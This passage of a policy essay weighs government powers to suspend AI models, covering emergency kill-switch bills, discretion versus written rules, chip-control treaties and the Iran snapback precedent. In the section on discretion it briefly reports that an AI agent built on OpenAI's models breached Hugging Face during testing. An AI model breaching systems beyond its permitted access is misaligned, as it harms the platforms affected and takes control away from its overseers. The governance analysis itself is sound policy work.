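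The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for a "serious and immediate danger", and it promises due process. A weakness is that the secretary's power to halt models would take effect more than a year before most of the safety rules that would help define unacceptable danger.

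### Too many deciders

Other proposals would give similar powers to other officials. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Recommendations that California Governor Newsom released on 18 November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

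A second authority is useful if the first ignores a real danger, perhaps because it favours the company. But a developer that satisfies the Commerce Department might still be under a California order with different conditions. The developer has less reason to pay for the fixes Commerce requires if it can't count on getting access back. The authorities could avoid this by agreeing on one test for restoring access, even if each kept its own power to suspend it.

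The July FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It still might not have prevented the Fable 5 order, because the Commerce Department cited military-intelligence uses and controls on emerging technology, and it could cite those grounds again. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would also leave export controls in place. If the department found the new procedure too demanding, it could therefore go back to sending export-control letters, unless Congress prohibited this too.

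### Discretion or fixed rules?

Discretion has three main advantages. An official can act before anyone has assembled a case that would persuade a court, and can rely on secret evidence, such as an intelligence report that a foreign military has found a way to misuse a model. The official can also respond to dangers that nobody thought to write into the law.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a written rule can miss the cases it is meant to cover. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, yet the bill might well not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved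 a model that OpenAI had not released.

But an official with wide discretion can also use it against a company for reasons other than a breach, and the Pentagon dispute shows that this is a practical concern. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the risk might justify weaker emergency powers even in the eyes of people who take AI risk seriously. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock says that emergency shutdowns and broad rulemaking are the easiest powers for a president who dislikes a company to abuse.

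Unwritten standards also prevent legislators and other developers from knowing what would lead to a suspension. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick in June asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" were behind the Fable 5 order and how the department would apply them in future, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. A rival developer needs the same information to avoid being suspended. Without it, the threat of suspension can make developers more cautious in general but can't direct them towards any particular safeguard.

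The right standard of proof depends on how much harm a delay could do. Suppose that suspending a model costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day and that, if the danger is real, each day of continued use brings a 10 per cent chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is then $100 million a day if the danger is real, so suspension is worthwhile if the chance that it is real exceeds 20 per cent. If the daily chance of an attack is only 2.5 per cent, the expected loss is $25 million, and the government should be at least 80 per cent sure that the danger is real before it suspends the model. Counting deaths or irreversible damage as well would justify acting on weaker evidence.

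This favours a low standard for the first few days of a severe emergency, but not for months, because the government can use the first suspension to investigate. The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of order follow this reasoning, though 45 days seems long for a preliminary determination. Officials and Anthropic needed less than half that time to examine the Fable 5 bypass, train a new classifier and test it.

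Rules can also leave some room for judgement. A law could list the known dangers and let an official act on an unlisted one for a week. A judge would have to approve any extension. Judges could examine secret evidence in private, as American courts do in some national security cases, and give the company an unclassified summary.

### Agreements between states

A country's courts can't settle whether another country has broken a treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving this job to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would check whether each country properly regulates its leading AI developers. Under a linked treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced AI chips.

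Belfield would start with a chip registry, then add random audits and on-chip security features, and finally use the agreement to reinforce the agency's safeguards. Belfield thinks AI may be easier to control this way than nuclear material. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Still, Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades.

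The agency would certify countries rather than companies, so a careful developer could lose its chips because its government regulated other developers badly. That may be tolerable, since the developer would have a reason to lobby for better regulation, but it would be less able to end the suspension by its own conduct. A careless developer in a certified country would keep its chips unless its own government acted. Belfield also envisages governments making chip access conditional at home, so that only developers who accept oversight could accumulate enough chips for the largest training runs.

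The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a more drastic draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, check how their owners used them, and keep chips from countries that didn't join. Belfield's plan lets compliant countries go on developing leading models under inspection, whereas this treaty would stop everyone from developing more dangerous models until it was safe to continue. Members would get chips for ordinary uses in return for giving up that development.

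Either treaty needs someone to rule on breaches, and the nuclear precedent suggests that the ruling may not be neutral. The IAEA's inspectors report what they find, but a board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, though all its members had the same inspectors' report.

Two rivals could do without a judge by using mutual verification, in which each side monitors the other and stops complying if it finds cheating. Each side then has a reason to comply as long as it values the other's restraint. A small country with no leading AI developers can't threaten much by dropping its own restrictions, so this method would work better between the US and China than in a treaty with a hundred members.

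False alarms are a serious problem for such a deal. Suppose that each side has a 5 per cent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If each side had to confirm its suspicion with an independent check that was also wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. So the sides should agree in advance to hold a second inspection before either abandons the deal, and to use smaller responses, such as a pause in chip deliveries, in doubtful cases.

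### The return of sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council has tried to find a way to reimpose a penalty automatically. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so.

Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the effect of the veto, in a procedure known as "snapback". If a party to the agreement complained of significant non-performance, the sanctions returned unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

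Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access, addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium and returned to talks with the US. The three governments didn't think Iran had done enough. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

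So the mechanism removed the Russian and Chinese veto, but it did not settle who had broken the agreement first. The US had left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the nuclear limits the following year. Iran, Russia and China argued that the Europeans had failed to keep their promises and so had no right to complain. In October the same three governments declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the restored sanctions had no legal force. The Europeans replied that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was far above the agreed limit.

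A similar dispute had arisen in 2020, when the US tried to trigger snapback itself. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt because the US had already left the agreement. A chip treaty should therefore specify who may bring a complaint, and whether a government loses that right if it has broken the treaty.

An expiry date on the power to withdraw access would also matter for chips, because it encourages the holder to act early, even if more negotiation might have worked. In the Iranian case, the Europeans' right to trigger snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so they had to use it before then or lose it. OpenAI was in a similar position when it gave notice to Cursor.

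Sanctions relief is also harder to restore than to suspend. Lifting the sanctions would take a new resolution, which the US, Britain or France could veto. Iran can't be sure that full compliance would bring relief, so it has less reason to comply. A chip treaty could avoid this problem by making the return of access automatic too, once inspectors confirmed that the country had met the stated conditions.

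Automatic sanctions still depend on governments to apply them, and a country that rejects the finding can keep trading with the target. A chip embargo would be less vulnerable to this, because a few countries control the most advanced manufacturing. If the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan all accepted a finding, Russia's rejection of it would hardly matter.

### What to settle in advance

The bills and past disputes support six features that a government, supplier or treaty could settle before any breach. Most have been used before, though usually separately or in a weaker form.

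| Feature | What it should contain | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow written condition | An act that outsiders can check, such as delivering a test report | Yes, in parts of the January 2026 rule on H200 chips. The Fable 5 letter had none |
| Notice | Time to fix the breach, except in an emergency | Partly. The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days, and OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks but named no public condition |
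| Graded response | Small cuts for small breaches, and restoration in steps | Yes. Microsoft disabled only some services, and the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to selected users first |
| Named test for restoration | The test, who runs it and what counts as a pass | Partly. Officials tested Fable 5's new safeguards, but the Commerce Department had published no pass mark |
| Deadline | A date when the suspension ends unless the decider justifies it again | Not in these AI cases. The July FRONTIER Act would require one |
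| Appeal | A quick hearing before someone who did not order the suspension | Partly. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court, but no court ruled on the Fable 5 order |

A deadline could be easy to add, even to an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department could put an expiry date in its next letter without waiting for Congress, and renew the letter if the danger remained. An appeal is harder to arrange, because Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary court review. Until Congress changes that, a developer's best protection is probably a condition so clear that the department would be embarrassed to deny the developer had met it.
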